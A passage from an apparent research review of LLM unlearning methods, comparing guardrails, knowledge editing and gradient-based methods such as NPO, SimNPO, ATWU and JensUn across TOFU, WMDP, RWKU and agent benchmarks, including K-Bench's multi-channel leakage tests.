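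The plain prompt is the worst of the guardrails in the first study, since it suppresses little of the target knowledge and lowers the MMLU score by ten points. ECO keeps more general knowledge than RMU or NPO, though it loses 1.7 points here. Its near-zero biology score is not strong evidence of successful unlearning, because Kim and colleagues required the model to write out one of the options, and only 1.6% of its biology replies under ECO did so. The rates for RMU and NPO were also low, at 7.5% and 4.0%. A retrained reference model would presumably pick an option and be right about a quarter of the time.

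In the second study, the prompted filter, which Pan and Wang adapted from Thaker and colleagues, refused only 47.0% of the hazardous biology questions and more than a quarter of the harmless ones. ICCU did far better on both counts, but its result may be too favourable. The request sizes Pan and Wang give for the three WMDP subjects (1,273, 1,987 and 408 samples) add up to the benchmark's 3,668 test questions, so ICCU apparently derived its rules from the same questions it then had to refuse. RMU and NPO may also have done unusually badly. RMU lost 15 points on MMLU here but only 1.4 in Liu and colleagues' test, perhaps because of poor settings or because three requests in a row did more damage than one.

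Trained classifiers are better than prompted filters on familiar questions. On the 10% TOFU task with Llama-3-8B, Pan and Wang found that the prompted filter refused 50.7% of forget-set questions and 14.8% of retained ones, while a classifier refused every forget-set question and no retained ones. But on translated questions, the classifier caught only 49.2% of the forget set in French and 11.3% in Russian. ICCU, which uses a multilingual embedding model, caught 93.8% and 94.5%.

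The difference between prompts and filters is even clearer under deliberate attack. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often guardrails recognised forget-set questions from the 10% TOFU task before and after a jailbreak. The rate fell from 77.8% to 31.4% for in-context unlearning and from 72.0% to 49.0% for a plain prompt. It stayed at 94.3% for a prompt that acts as a filter, and fell only from 96.8% to 95.6% for Thaker and colleagues' guardrail. The paper gives all four guardrails exactly the same retention score as the original model, which suggests that the score left out false refusals. Counting them would have substantially lowered the retention score of the prompted filter in Pan and Wang's test.

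### A growing forget list

Thaker and colleagues expected guardrails to get worse and slower as the list of forbidden topics grows, and thought this could give fine-tuning an advantage. Their Llama filter did get worse with a longer list. With 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors on the list, the system answered 75.3% of retained questions, but with 5% it answered only 9.9%. The drop may be due to the length of the list or the particular names on it.

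Later guardrails reduce the problem by consulting only the relevant part of the list. ICCU groups each forget set into clusters of similar questions, has a language model write one refusal rule per cluster, and discards the original data. It then checks whether each new question is close to any cluster. If so, a language model reads the rules of the nearest clusters and decides whether to refuse. A new unlearning request adds rules without altering the old ones, and an operator can reverse a request by deleting its rules. Pan and Wang ran 20 requests in sequence on TOFU and found that refusal rates for the earlier ones barely changed.

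Fine-tuning did no better over a long series of requests. In Kim and colleagues' test of 20 successive requests, NPO made the model practically unusable after a few. With RMU, utility fell more slowly, to about 75% of the original, but the model still leaked on indirect questions at nearly 40% of the original rate. CURE stayed stable. So the evidence now favours guardrails for frequent requests, although it comes mostly from researchers testing their own guardrails. Guardrails also slow responses because they do extra work on every question. On TOFU, ECO took 1.38 times as long as the unprotected model and CURE took 1.32 times as long.

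### Knowledge editing as a baseline

Unlike a guardrail, knowledge editing changes the model. Developers normally use it for corrections, such as replacing a former prime minister's name with the current one. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used existing editing methods to replace correct answers with "I don't know" and asked whether this could compete with unlearning methods.

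They tested five knowledge-editing methods. ROME treats part of the network as a lookup table, with the subject of a question as the key and the stored fact as the value. It adjusts the weights so that the key returns a new value. MEMIT does this for many facts at once. AlphaEdit refines MEMIT by confining the weight change to directions that should leave other stored knowledge intact. GRACE and WISE keep their edits in an added memory, which the model uses when it gets a relevant question.

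The first task was to forget 40 of TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and world facts, which the models had learned in their original training. The second was to forget 20 of 400 questions about invented contracts, from the PISTOL dataset, after fine-tuning the models on all 400. The table gives the word overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones. Before unlearning, the overlap was 0.82 on the real facts and 1.00 on the contracts.

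| Method | Real facts, forget | Real facts, retain | Contracts, forget | Contracts, retain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradDiff | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Refusal training | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit and WISE did best on the real facts, without the retain data that GradDiff and refusal training use. Rewording also affected AlphaEdit least, raising its forget-set overlap from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for GradDiff. ROME and MEMIT ruined the model because they make too many separate changes to the weights. Li and colleagues fixed this by joining five questions into one and editing them together, which is possible because many questions can share the answer "I don't know". With 80 questions to forget,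 merging brought ROME to 1.622 and MEMIT to 1.632 on a score where 2 is ideal and a useless or unchanged model gets about 1. AlphaEdit scored 1.636 and GradDiff 1.596.

The order reversed on the contracts. GradDiff and refusal training removed most of the targeted material and kept most of the rest, whereas WISE removed too little and AlphaEdit cut the overlap on retained material by three-quarters. With 40 contract questions to remove instead of 20, AlphaEdit's overlap on retained material fell to 0.01. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store knowledge from original training and from fine-tuning differently, and that editing suits knowledge from original training.

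Even on real facts, the editing methods don't lead consistently. On Mistral-7B, the same score is 1.52 for GradDiff, 1.40 for AlphaEdit and 1.08 for WISE. The baselines also had little tuning. Li and colleagues took learning rates from the PISTOL paper and weighted GradDiff's two terms equally. On Llama-3.1-8B, GradDiff left a forget-set overlap of 0.97, so it had hardly unlearned anything at those settings. The study leaves out NPO and RMU, and its largest forget set has 80 questions, compared with 400 in TOFU's 10% task. The results are a good reason to include AlphaEdit and WISE in future comparisons, particularly for knowledge from original training, but they don't establish that either method beats a well-tuned gradient method.

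### Hiding or removing

The main objection to guardrails is that the knowledge stays in the weights. *Distinguishable Deletion* argues that attackers will keep finding new ways to extract it. Pan and Wang concede that ICCU suppresses the knowledge without erasing it. The same objection applies to some editing methods, such as GRACE and WISE, which place their edits beside the original knowledge.

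Whether guardrails are enough depends on who can access the model's weights. A guardrail is useless once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Thaker and colleagues respond that, in privacy cases, unlearning may also be pointless once the original weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. That is true, but it doesn't apply to a developer who wants to unlearn something before the first release. Of the two approaches, only changing the weights could work for that developer.

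They treat dangerous knowledge a little differently, suggesting that developers who build on a public model have their own reasons to switch to a safer version, such as protecting their users and avoiding liability. This may hold for honest developers, but a person who wants the knowledge can keep the old copy.

The legal question is more open. If a law requires a company to delete data from the model itself, a filter will not satisfy it. Thaker and colleagues accept that future rules may require changes to the weights, but they doubt that current fine-tuning methods would comply either, because other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned material from fine-tuned models, including the Harry Potter one. They also think a legal requirement to fine-tune would need much stricter definitions and tests than researchers have now.

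The objection is much weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, because users only see outputs and either approach can keep the material out of them. The remaining risk is that users will find a way around the guardrail. Thaker and colleagues left this risk out by assuming honest users, though they acknowledge that prompts may be especially vulnerable. The jailbreak results from 2026 support that concern and also suggest that filters hold up much better.

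Their own claim is narrower than the view that has grown out of their work. They "do not claim" that prompts and filters are "universal solutions to the problem of unlearning", and they say their methods don't meet its formal definitions. They recommend guardrails as a first check on any method that needs more compute, as a stopgap until a developer can fine-tune the model, and as a source of example answers for that fine-tuning. They also ask for measures that distinguish guardrails from fine-tuning. Most benchmarks score only a model's outputs, so a fine-tuned model gets no extra credit for removing information that a filter only hides. On this argument, researchers who value removal for its own sake would have to test the weights directly.

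## The view that newer methods are real improvements

Most newer methods fix a specific fault in gradient ascent, and their designers argue that the gains come from these fixes and not from lucky hyperparameter settings. Several recent papers support this with comparisons in which the older methods were also tuned.

### A push that never fades

A language model computes the probability p of an answer token from raw scores, one for each possible token. Ordinary training minimizes −log p, whose slope with respect to the answer token's raw score is −(1 − p). As p approaches 1, the slope approaches 0, so training slows down by itself. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, whose slope is 1 − p. As p falls toward 0, this slope grows toward its maximum of 1. It is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.999 when p is 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the model has already forgotten, and it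 has no stopping point because log p has no lower limit.

NPO gives the loss a floor. Let r = log p(y|x) − log p₀(y|x), the change in the log-probability of the whole answer since unlearning began. It starts at 0 and becomes negative. Since (p/p₀)^β equals e^(βr), the NPO loss for one example is

(2/β) log(1 + e^(βr))

As r falls, e^(βr) shrinks toward 0 and so does the loss, which can never go below 0. Differentiating with respect to r gives NPO's fading weight in a form that is easier to read:

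W = 2e^(βr) / (1 + e^(βr)) = 2 / (1 + e^(−βr))

With β = 0.1, W is 2/(1 + e) ≈ 0.54 after the log-probability has dropped by 10, and 2/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.01 after it has dropped by 50.

Because r adds up the changes over all tokens, W depends on the length of the answer. In a 20-token answer, a drop of 50 in r means that each token is about 12 times less likely on average. In a 200-token passage, the same drop makes W just as small, but each token has lost only about 22% of its probability. NPO can therefore almost stop unlearning a long text that the model still largely knows.

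SimNPO replaces r with the average loss per token, u, and drops the original model from the formula. In the form that Yüce and colleagues give, its loss is

(2/β) log(1 + e^(−β(u − δ)))

where δ is an adjustable margin. The corresponding weight is 2 / (1 + e^(β(u − δ))), so the brake responds to how well the model knows a typical token, whatever the length of the answer. The reason for dropping the original model, according to Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, is that it biases NPO toward examples that are easy to forget. The formulas show how this can happen. NPO starts every example at a weight of 1, even if the model barely knew the answer. With the settings that Yüce and colleagues' search chose for TOFU (β = 2.82, δ = 0.03), SimNPO also gives a weight of 1 to a memorized answer with u = 0.03. But an answer with u = 1, whose typical token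 has a probability of 37%, starts at only 0.12. SimNPO later took first place in the OpenUnlearning comparison.

Neither brake specifies what a good final answer looks like. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the likelihood that a retrained model assigns to the true answers in TOFU's forget set. The values varied widely because some answers are easier to guess from the retained data than others, so no single loss value is right for all of them. Lu and colleagues also scored three responses to one question by their log-likelihood under the original model. The original model's correct answer scored −0.007, the retrained model's plausible wrong title −1.00, and a collapsed model's repetition of the word "keen" −1.50. An objective that rewards unlikely text therefore gives a better score to the gibberish than to the plausible title, a criticism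 they also make of NPO.

Their alternative, DareU, trains a classifier to estimate which data owner's material a response came from. It then uses reinforcement learning to push the estimate for the forget set's owner toward 0, which is the right target for every example. In the same example, the classifier scored the correct answer 0.9998, the plausible wrong title 0.006 and the gibberish 0.28. However, the method depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the developer needs to know who owned which training data.

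### When gradient ascent can and can't work

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, trace the failures of ascent to correlations between the forget set and the retain set. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should be about as accurate on it as on new test examples. They prove that the chance of a gap of ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples to forget. For 400 examples and a gap of 0.1, that is 0.0007. If test accuracy is high, a properly unlearned model should therefore still do well on the forget set. Ascent lowers that accuracy, moving the model away from the retrained one.

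They also study logistic regression, a simple model that learns one weight per feature. Their unlearning objective is the retain loss minus the forget loss, as in GradDiff with λ = 1, plus a penalty on large weights. Suppose a feature that always points to the right label appears in 60 of 90 retain examples and 3 of 10 forget examples. With a penalty of 0.1, their formulas give this feature a weight of 1.46 in the original model. Retraining raises it to 1.50, because the feature is more common among the retain examples, but the unlearning objective lowers it to 1.16. Steps toward that solution take the model further from the retrained one, so stopping early doesn't help.

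Training further on the retain set may not repair the damage either. In a small nonlinear example, the combined objective moved the model into a different local minimum, which further training can't easily leave, while retraining stayed near the original minimum.

The main experiments compared the predictions of 100 unlearned image classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. On one forget set, some runs that combined ascent and descent succeeded, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining. Plain ascent could appear to remove ten random examples only if the researcher knew in advance which learning rate to use and when to stop.

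A proof from the same year reaches the opposite conclusion. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, show that a single ascent step of the right size is enough in linear models and small two-layer networks. Training a linear classifier tends toward weights of the form

w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λₘyₘxₘ

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and λᵢ measures how much the example contributes. The loss gradient for one example points along yᵢxᵢ, so one ascent step can subtract exactly that example's term. What remains is a sum over the retained examples, close to what retraining would produce. For a forget set with several examples, each needs its own step size.

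The proof requires training examples that hardly overlap. With 1,000 examples of roughly unit length, the linear version allows a dot product of at most 0.000025 between any two, compared with about 1 for identical examples. The two-layer version is stricter. Under these conditions, removing one example leaves the contributions of the others almost unchanged, and the problem that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues describe doesn't arise. Melamed and colleagues found that the result got worse as the step size moved away from the right value.

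Language data violates the no-overlap condition because answers about two invented authors share most of their words and sentence patterns. But the names, dates and titles in those answers are mostly unique to one author. A model retrained without those answers can't guess such facts and has low accuracy on them, so lowering the unlearned model's accuracy on them is partly correct. This suggests applying gradient ascent only to the tokens that carry facts, although neither paper tests the idea on language models.

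### Learned token weights

Yüce and colleagues do test it. Their method, ATWU, counts a token as specific to the forget set if the model can suppress it without doing worse on retained text. A small scoring function takes the model's activations at each token and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. All weights start at one half. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the scoring function, and a penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen level so that the function can't select every token or none. ATWU also replaces log p with p^β log p, which has a minimum of −1/(eβ).

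They gave every method in their main TOFU comparison the same two-stage search. The first stage ran 50 trials per method on the 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from the settings recommended by the method's inventors. The search maximized extraction strength on retained answers minus extraction strength on forget-set answers. The second stage moved the best settings to Llama-3.1-8B and used five more trials to retune only the learning rate. For RWKU, the benchmark about real people, the first stage had 20 short trials at a fixed learning rate, and the second again had five.

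The final test was stricter than the search target. GPT-5.4-mini judged each model's answers to several paraphrases of every question, with and without other question-answer pairs before it. On the forget set, only the most revealing answer counted. The score is the percentage drop in this worst-case result minus the percentage drop in the average result on retained questions. For example, ATWU scored 91.7 on the 10% TOFU task because its result fell 95.2% on the forget set and 3.5% on retained questions.

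The table gives the scores for that task and for RWKU. The win rate compares the TOFU model's answers to ordinary prompts with the original model's, and 50 means they are equally good. WGA is GradDiff with a forget loss that fades, SatImp derives token weights from the model's own probabilities, and JensUn is a 2025 method described below. DPO is the preference technique that NPO derives from, and here it trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer.

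| Method | TOFU 10%, Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate after TOFU | RWKU, Phi-3-Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATWU | 91.7 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| JensUn | 88.3 | 11.0 | 49.3 |
| RMU | 85.9 | 50.5 | – |
| SatImp | 75.6 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| SimNPO | 62.8 | 50.5 | 22.1 |
| WGA | 62.1 | 60.0 | 51.9 |
| DPO | 44.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 48.5 | 8.5 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 | 48.0 | 45.2 |

JensUn came second on TOFU, but its text was so repetitive that Yüce and colleagues don't treat it as a serious rival there. RMU's score of 85.9 contradicts earlier comparisons, including the one in which Wang and colleagues ranked RMU last. The search selected layer 4 and a scale of c = 4.39, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues tried, but its learning rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ was about 22 times their default. The wrong layer or learning rate may therefore explain the earlier results better than the wrong scale.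 Performance on retained questions also dropped less with RMU (1.3%) than with ATWU (3.5%).

The gap between GradDiff and WGA is the best evidence for a brake on ascent, because the methods differ mainly in that one respect. Adding the brake raised the score by 40 points on TOFU and by 7 on RWKU. Another test, on the 1-billion-parameter model, found that choosing the correct tokens helped little without the brake. Plain ascent with correct labels for the fact-bearing tokens scored 39.5. The brake alone, a fading loss applied to every token, scored 41.5, and combining it with the labels scored 86.2. ATWU reached 78.1 without labels.

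ATWU did less well on the 1% task, where it scored 50.0 on the larger model and 29.5 on the smaller one. DPO, the older method, scored 70.6 and 72.2. Yüce and colleagues think the scoring function had too few examples to learn from. The 1% forget set has only 40 questions, so a few answers can change the score a lot, but DPO scored higher on both models.

### Separating the two kinds of material

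Tang and Khanna add a term, CLReg, to existing unlearning objectives. CLReg works on the average activation vector that the model computes for a text, normally in the last layer. On TOFU, it pulls the vector for each forget-set example toward the vector for the same example with a paraphrased question, and pushes it away from the vectors for retained examples. If the model stores forget-set and retained material further apart, the forget term should do less damage to the retained material.

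They first tuned five base methods and then tried up to 20 settings of the new term on top of each. Their score, from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of forgetting and retained ability. The table shows this score before and after adding CLReg. The RMU row has no second figure because they didn't combine RMU with CLReg.

| Base method | TOFU, 8B | TOFU, 3B | MUSE books | MUSE news | WMDP cybersecurity |
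| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradDiff | 0.665 → 0.722 | 0.684 → 0.770 | 0.411 → 0.738 | 0.476 → 0.563 | 0.640 → 0.669 |
| NPO | 0.742 → 0.766 | 0.686 → 0.727 | 0.432 → 0.464 | 0.526 → 0.534 | 0.551 → 0.584 |
| SimNPO | 0.774 → 0.813 | 0.713 → 0.787 | 0.740 → 0.749 | 0.461 → 0.572 | 0.633 → 0.674 |
| RMU | 0.704 | 0.696 | 0.689 | 0.506 | 0.677 |

Adding CLReg raised the score in all 25 combinations of method and test, by 0.004 to 0.326. GradDiff with CLReg beat plain SimNPO on three of the five tests and almost tied with it on the MUSE books, so adding CLReg can matter more than the choice of base method.

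Random variation doesn't explain the gain. Tang and Khanna repeated the SimNPO comparison on the 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, and CLReg added 0.100 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The 20 extra settings aren't the main cause either, since 14 of 16 variants of the term beat plain NPO or SimNPO on TOFU.

Training time explains more of CLReg's lead. In these reruns, SimNPO scored 0.688 after the standard ten passes through the data, and SimNPO with CLReg scored 0.785. Plain SimNPO reached 0.734 after fifteen passes, which closes about half the gap. Fifteen passes is a fair comparison because CLReg adds 42% to SimNPO's running time on the 8-billion-parameter model.

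The forgetting score also doesn't reflect a loss of text quality, because garbled text fails to reproduce the answer too. At the default strength, the model's answers to forget-set questions became repetitive, and a gibberish detector's average probability that they were clean text fell from 0.87 to 0.59. At 0.3 times the default strength, the text was as clean as before and the score was still 0.766, so this result is better evidence for the method than the one at the default strength.

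Privacy results were mixed. On the 3-billion-parameter TOFU model, CLReg moved SimNPO's PrivLeak score from −62 to −4, close to the ideal of 0. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the score went from −49 to +55, a change from too little forgetting to too much.

### A bounded loss with a fixed target

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, agree that the model needs a target. Their method, JensUn, trains it to answer forget-set questions with a fixed phrase, "No idea", and to reproduce the original model's predictions on the retain set. Both terms use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probability distributions P and Q with average M, this is

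JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

It is 0 when the distributions are the same and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

Ordinary training on a refusal also has a loss with a floor, so Singh and colleagues justify their own loss by its smaller first steps. Let q be the probability the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The total size of the gradient on the model's raw scores is 2(1 − q) for the usual KL loss and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for theirs. When q is 0.001, as it might be before unlearning starts, these are 2.0 and 0.007. The retain term has no gradient at that point, because the model still matches the original exactly. The KL loss therefore makes large changes before the retain term can oppose them, while in JensUn the gradients of both terms start small and grow together.

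They tested this on LPF, a new dataset about five lesser-known historical topics such as the Cod Wars. Its forget set has 100 questions. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question, both with and without other questions before it. The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B. As before, the ideal win rate is 50.

| Method | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Win rate |
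| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 50 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 48 |
| KL loss | 1.0% | 51.3% | 36 |
| GradDiff | 2.0% | 46.8% | 22 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 27 |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 37 |
| SimNPO | 32.0% | 50.4% | 10 |

The KL row is the most informative comparison because it tests the usual divergence against JensUn's. The two losses produced about equal forgetting, but the model trained with JensUn scored 4.7 points higher on retained knowledge and gave much better answers. JensUn's lead over RMU and SimNPO is less certain because Singh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the retain weight, and RMU in particular depends heavily on the choice of layer.

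On RWKU, JensUn lowered worst-case accuracy on forget-set questions from 78.6% to 6.1%, while GradDiff lowered it to 22.1%, SimNPO to 42.7% and NPO to 50.4%. JensUn preserved slightly more of the knowledge it was meant to retain than GradDiff did, and slightly less than SimNPO.

JensUn's good text quality in these tests is hard to reconcile with its win rate of 11 in Yüce and colleagues' TOFU test. They measured a win rate of 46.5 on RWKU, so its text quality doesn't collapse on every benchmark. For TOFU, they selected settings using only extraction strength, which can't detect repetitive text, and they may have chosen settings that were too aggressive. The same settings gave erratic results on smaller forget sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, JensUn scored 88.3 on the 5% task and 0 on the 1% task.

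### Results for methods the authors did not invent

ATWU, CLReg and JensUn each did best in a paper by their own inventors. Even with equal tuning budgets, inventors choose the tests and the search target, and either choice can favour their method. Yüce and colleagues' search rewarded breaking exact matches with the true answer, and ATWU concentrates on the tokens those matches require. This overlap didn't decide the TOFU result, because RMU scored higher than ATWU on the search target (0.956 against 0.940) and still lost under the judge. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the win rate rewards answers as good as the original model's, and JensUn's retain term trains the model to imitate the original. Imitating the original is a reasonable goal for unlearning, but on this measure it gives JensUn an advantage over methods that train on the retain set's text.

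The scores for the baselines are more trustworthy, since neither Yüce and colleagues nor Tang and Khanna invented GradDiff, NPO or SimNPO. Together, the two groups ran 12 tests that included all three methods: three TOFU tasks on each of two models, RWKU, and the five tests in the CLReg table. NPO beat GradDiff in 10 of them, once by only 0.002, and SimNPO beat GradDiff in 9. This is good evidence that limiting gradient ascent was a real improvement. The evidence that SimNPO improves on NPO is weaker. SimNPO beat NPO in 8 of the 12 tests but lost on all three TOFU tasks with the smaller model.

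GradDiff's two wins over NPO came on RWKU and the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the only two of the 12 tests that target knowledge from a model's original training. Singh and colleagues also found GradDiff well ahead of NPO on RWKU. More tuning might improve GradDiff further, since in Yüce and colleagues' search on RWKU its results improved as the learning rate fell, and the best value was close to the bottom of the range they allowed. The advantage of NPO and SimNPO may therefore apply mostly to facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, which are the easiest to test but not what most developers need to remove.

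JensUn is the only one of the three new methods that another group has tested here. On RWKU, Yüce and colleagues scored it at 49.3 and GradDiff, the older method, at 45.2. JensUn still scored higher, but the gap is small given that each method was run only once.

After tuning, RMU, which dates from early 2024, beat the later methods SimNPO, WGA and SatImp, which complicates the idea that newer methods are better. On the 10% TOFU task, ATWU leads GradDiff by 69 points but RMU by only 6. If Yüce and colleagues had left RMU out, or run it with a poor choice of layer, their method would have appeared to lead the next usable one by 16 points.

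## The view that existing tests cannot show progress by any method

All of these comparisons assume that a better benchmark score means better unlearning. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Position*, which has the same lead author as the guardrail study. They call current benchmarks "limited measures of progress in the best case" and misleading in the worst.

A survey of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 found that 82% judged methods with one set of questions about the forgotten material and a separate set about everything else. The TOFU and WMDP benchmarks accounted for 31% of the papers. A flaw in this format would weaken much of the evidence for both older and newer methods.

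### Harmless changes to popular benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues assumed a well-meaning user who asks ordinary English questions on the benchmark's topic, rather than an attacker. They altered the questions in ways that shouldn't matter if unlearning had worked.

One prompt combined two TOFU questions, the first about an author on the forget list who was born in Astana and the second about a retained author who was born in Accra. The retrained reference model got the first name wrong and the second right. The model trained to refuse answered neither question. ECO, a guardrail that garbles any question its classifier flags, did not flag the prompt, so the model gave the forgotten author's name. Across the 10% task, refusal training and ECO did much worse on retained questions in pairs than on the same questions alone, because they tended to refuse the whole prompt. Gradient ascent did worse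 than either on single retained questions, but pairing hardly changed its score.

For WMDP, they edited the MMLU questions that measure retained knowledge, replacing one wrong answer option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget documents. Accuracy fell by 12% for the original Zephyr-7B model and by 27% for the model after RMU. In college biology, the drops were 2% and 20%. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training fell below random guessing in every subject. RMU seems to make the model malfunction when certain words appear, even in questions about something else.

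Any method can score well on benchmarks with separate forget and retain questions if it can tell the two sets apart, which can be very easy. When Thaker and colleagues applied the guardrail study's name search to the questions as well as the answers, it caught at least 99.7% of TOFU's forget-set questions on every task. For WMDP, the first version of ECO trained its classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget documents. The testing software put a phrase naming the subject before each question, and that phrase included the word "college" for many MMLU questions but never for WMDP ones. Without the phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

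Filters can still work on WMDP. Thaker and colleagues trained their own classifier on some of the questions and tested it on others. It lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%, about as far as RMU did, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by four points, compared with one point for RMU. The standard test couldn't distinguish a classifier that detected dangerous questions from one that detected a stock phrase.

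Later work found similar problems. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark built around overlap between the forget and retain sets, reports that unlearned models fail when forget and retain questions are combined in simple ways. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), moving all the correct answers in a multiple-choice test to option D raised GradDiff's unlearning score from 76.0 to 100. The unlearned model was producing near-identical gibberish with a bias toward option A, so it almost never picked D and appeared to have forgotten everything.

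### Unlearning in a working agent

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *K-Bench* whether unlearned information stays forgotten when the model runs as an agent that reasons in steps and calls tools, such as a database lookup, before answering. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and trained three models on all of them. Each unlearning method then had to remove the facts about 1,000 people and keep those about the other 4,000.

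An agent produces much more text than its final answer. Yu and colleagues searched six channels for the secret: the written reasoning, the tool inputs, the tool inputs together with their results, the retrieved passages, the final answer, and a summary requested afterwards. They counted a question as leaked if the secret appeared in any channel. Before unlearning, the Llama-3.1-8B agent revealed the secret in its final answer on 15% of questions. Including the summary raised this to 68%, so a test of final answers alone would have missed most of what the model could reveal.

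They also tried storing the secrets in the prompt or in a searchable database instead of the weights. Tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE did not detect these secrets, because they examine only the weights, but the Llama agent leaked the secret on 22% to 86% of questions. One method, which filters the agent's reasoning, cut leaks through the final answer from 83% to 46% when the secret was in a structured database. The secret still appeared in the database tool's results on 86% of questions, as often as before. Missing such leaks is a serious problem for a company that audits a product with TOFU or MUSE. The leaks are weaker evidence against unlearning methods, since nobody designed them to clean a database and the company can delete the record directly.

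The main comparison therefore kept the secrets in the weights. Its score multiplies three terms:

K-Score = (1 − F) × (1 − |ΔR|) × (1 − D)

F is the average share of the secret that the leakiest channel reveals on forget-set questions. ΔR is the change in that share for retained people, whose details the agent should still give. D is the increase in the share of runs in which the agent breaks down, for example by never reaching a final answer. A perfect method scores 1, and a very bad result on any one term brings the score close to 0. On Llama, NPO had F = 0.389, caused no extra breakdowns and scored 0.445, so ΔR must have been about 0.27 in size.

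The leaderboard covers twenty published methods. If a method's agent broke down in at least half of its runs on either the forget set or the retain set, the leaderboard lists the method as a collapse instead of giving it a score. The table shows some of the results. FLAT trains the model toward refusals, LoKU trains small added matrices with its own forgetting loss, ELM erases a concept through low-rank changes to the weights, and SKU combines several losses, one of which rewards random answers.

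| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| FLAT | 0.763 | collapse | collapse |
| RMU | collapse | 0.726 | 0.530 |
| WGA | collapse | 0.722 | 0.513 |
| LoKU | collapse | collapse | 0.743 |
| ELM | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.708 |
| SKU | 0.374 | 0.385 | 0.519 |
| SimNPO | collapse | collapse | collapse |

FLAT led on Llama, RMU on Mistral and LoKU on Qwen. Sixteen of the twenty methods collapsed on Llama, eleven on Mistral and five on Qwen. Only ELM and SKU avoided collapse on all three models, but both scored lower on Mistral than the model without unlearning. SimNPO, which had come first in the OpenUnlearning comparison, collapsed on all three.

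The unlearning objective isn't always the cause of a collapse. In a control experiment, Yu and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama on biographies of other people, with no secret to learn or forget, and the agent still broke down on 93% of questions. Training on plain questions and answers had made it abandon the step-by-step format. Many of the collapses may have the same cause, and adding examples of agent behaviour to the training data might prevent them.

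The threshold is also a poor fit for Llama. Its agent broke down on 50.5% of forget-set questions before any unlearning, and the retrained reference broke down on 63%, so a method that reproduced the reference perfectly would have counted as a collapse. Even so, eight of the sixteen methods that collapsed on Llama broke the agent in every run, which is far worse than the reference.

Yu and colleagues also ranked the methods under a stricter rule. To qualify, a method had to keep at least 80% of the original model's correct answers about retained people, raise the breakdown rate by no more than 20 percentage points, and avoid collapse. Only ELM qualified on Llama, where the model still revealed about 65% of the secret material, compared with 79% before unlearning. ELM was also among the six methods that qualified on Mistral, where RMU ranked first, and the ten that qualified on Qwen, where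 LoKU ranked first.

None of the twenty was shown to have removed the secret. The best case for removal is FLAT on Llama. After FLAT, the model never output a full secret in any channel, even when the researchers reworded the question or asked it to complete a sentence. The original model leaked 70% of the time on that test. The treated model gave plausible but wrong values instead, which would happen if it had lost the information but might also happen if it had learned to suppress it. FLAT also kept only 73% of the correct answers about retained people, too few to qualify under the stricter rule. Yu and colleagues therefore credit FLAT with resisting extraction, but not with removing information.

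### Where the simple methods would rank

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues ran five simple methods on the same task. The table gives the methods' K-Scores. An asterisk marks a run that the leaderboard would have listed as a collapse because it broke the agent on at least half of the forget-set questions.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 0.231 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
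| Gradient ascent | 0.093* | 0.000* | 0.070* |
| GradDiff | 0.109* | 0.251* | 0.000* |
| NPO | 0.445 | 0.317* | 0.501 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.350 | 0.566 | 0.226 |
| Refusal training | 0.184* | 0.301 | 0.700 |
| Retrained reference | 0.669* | 0.871 | 0.927 |

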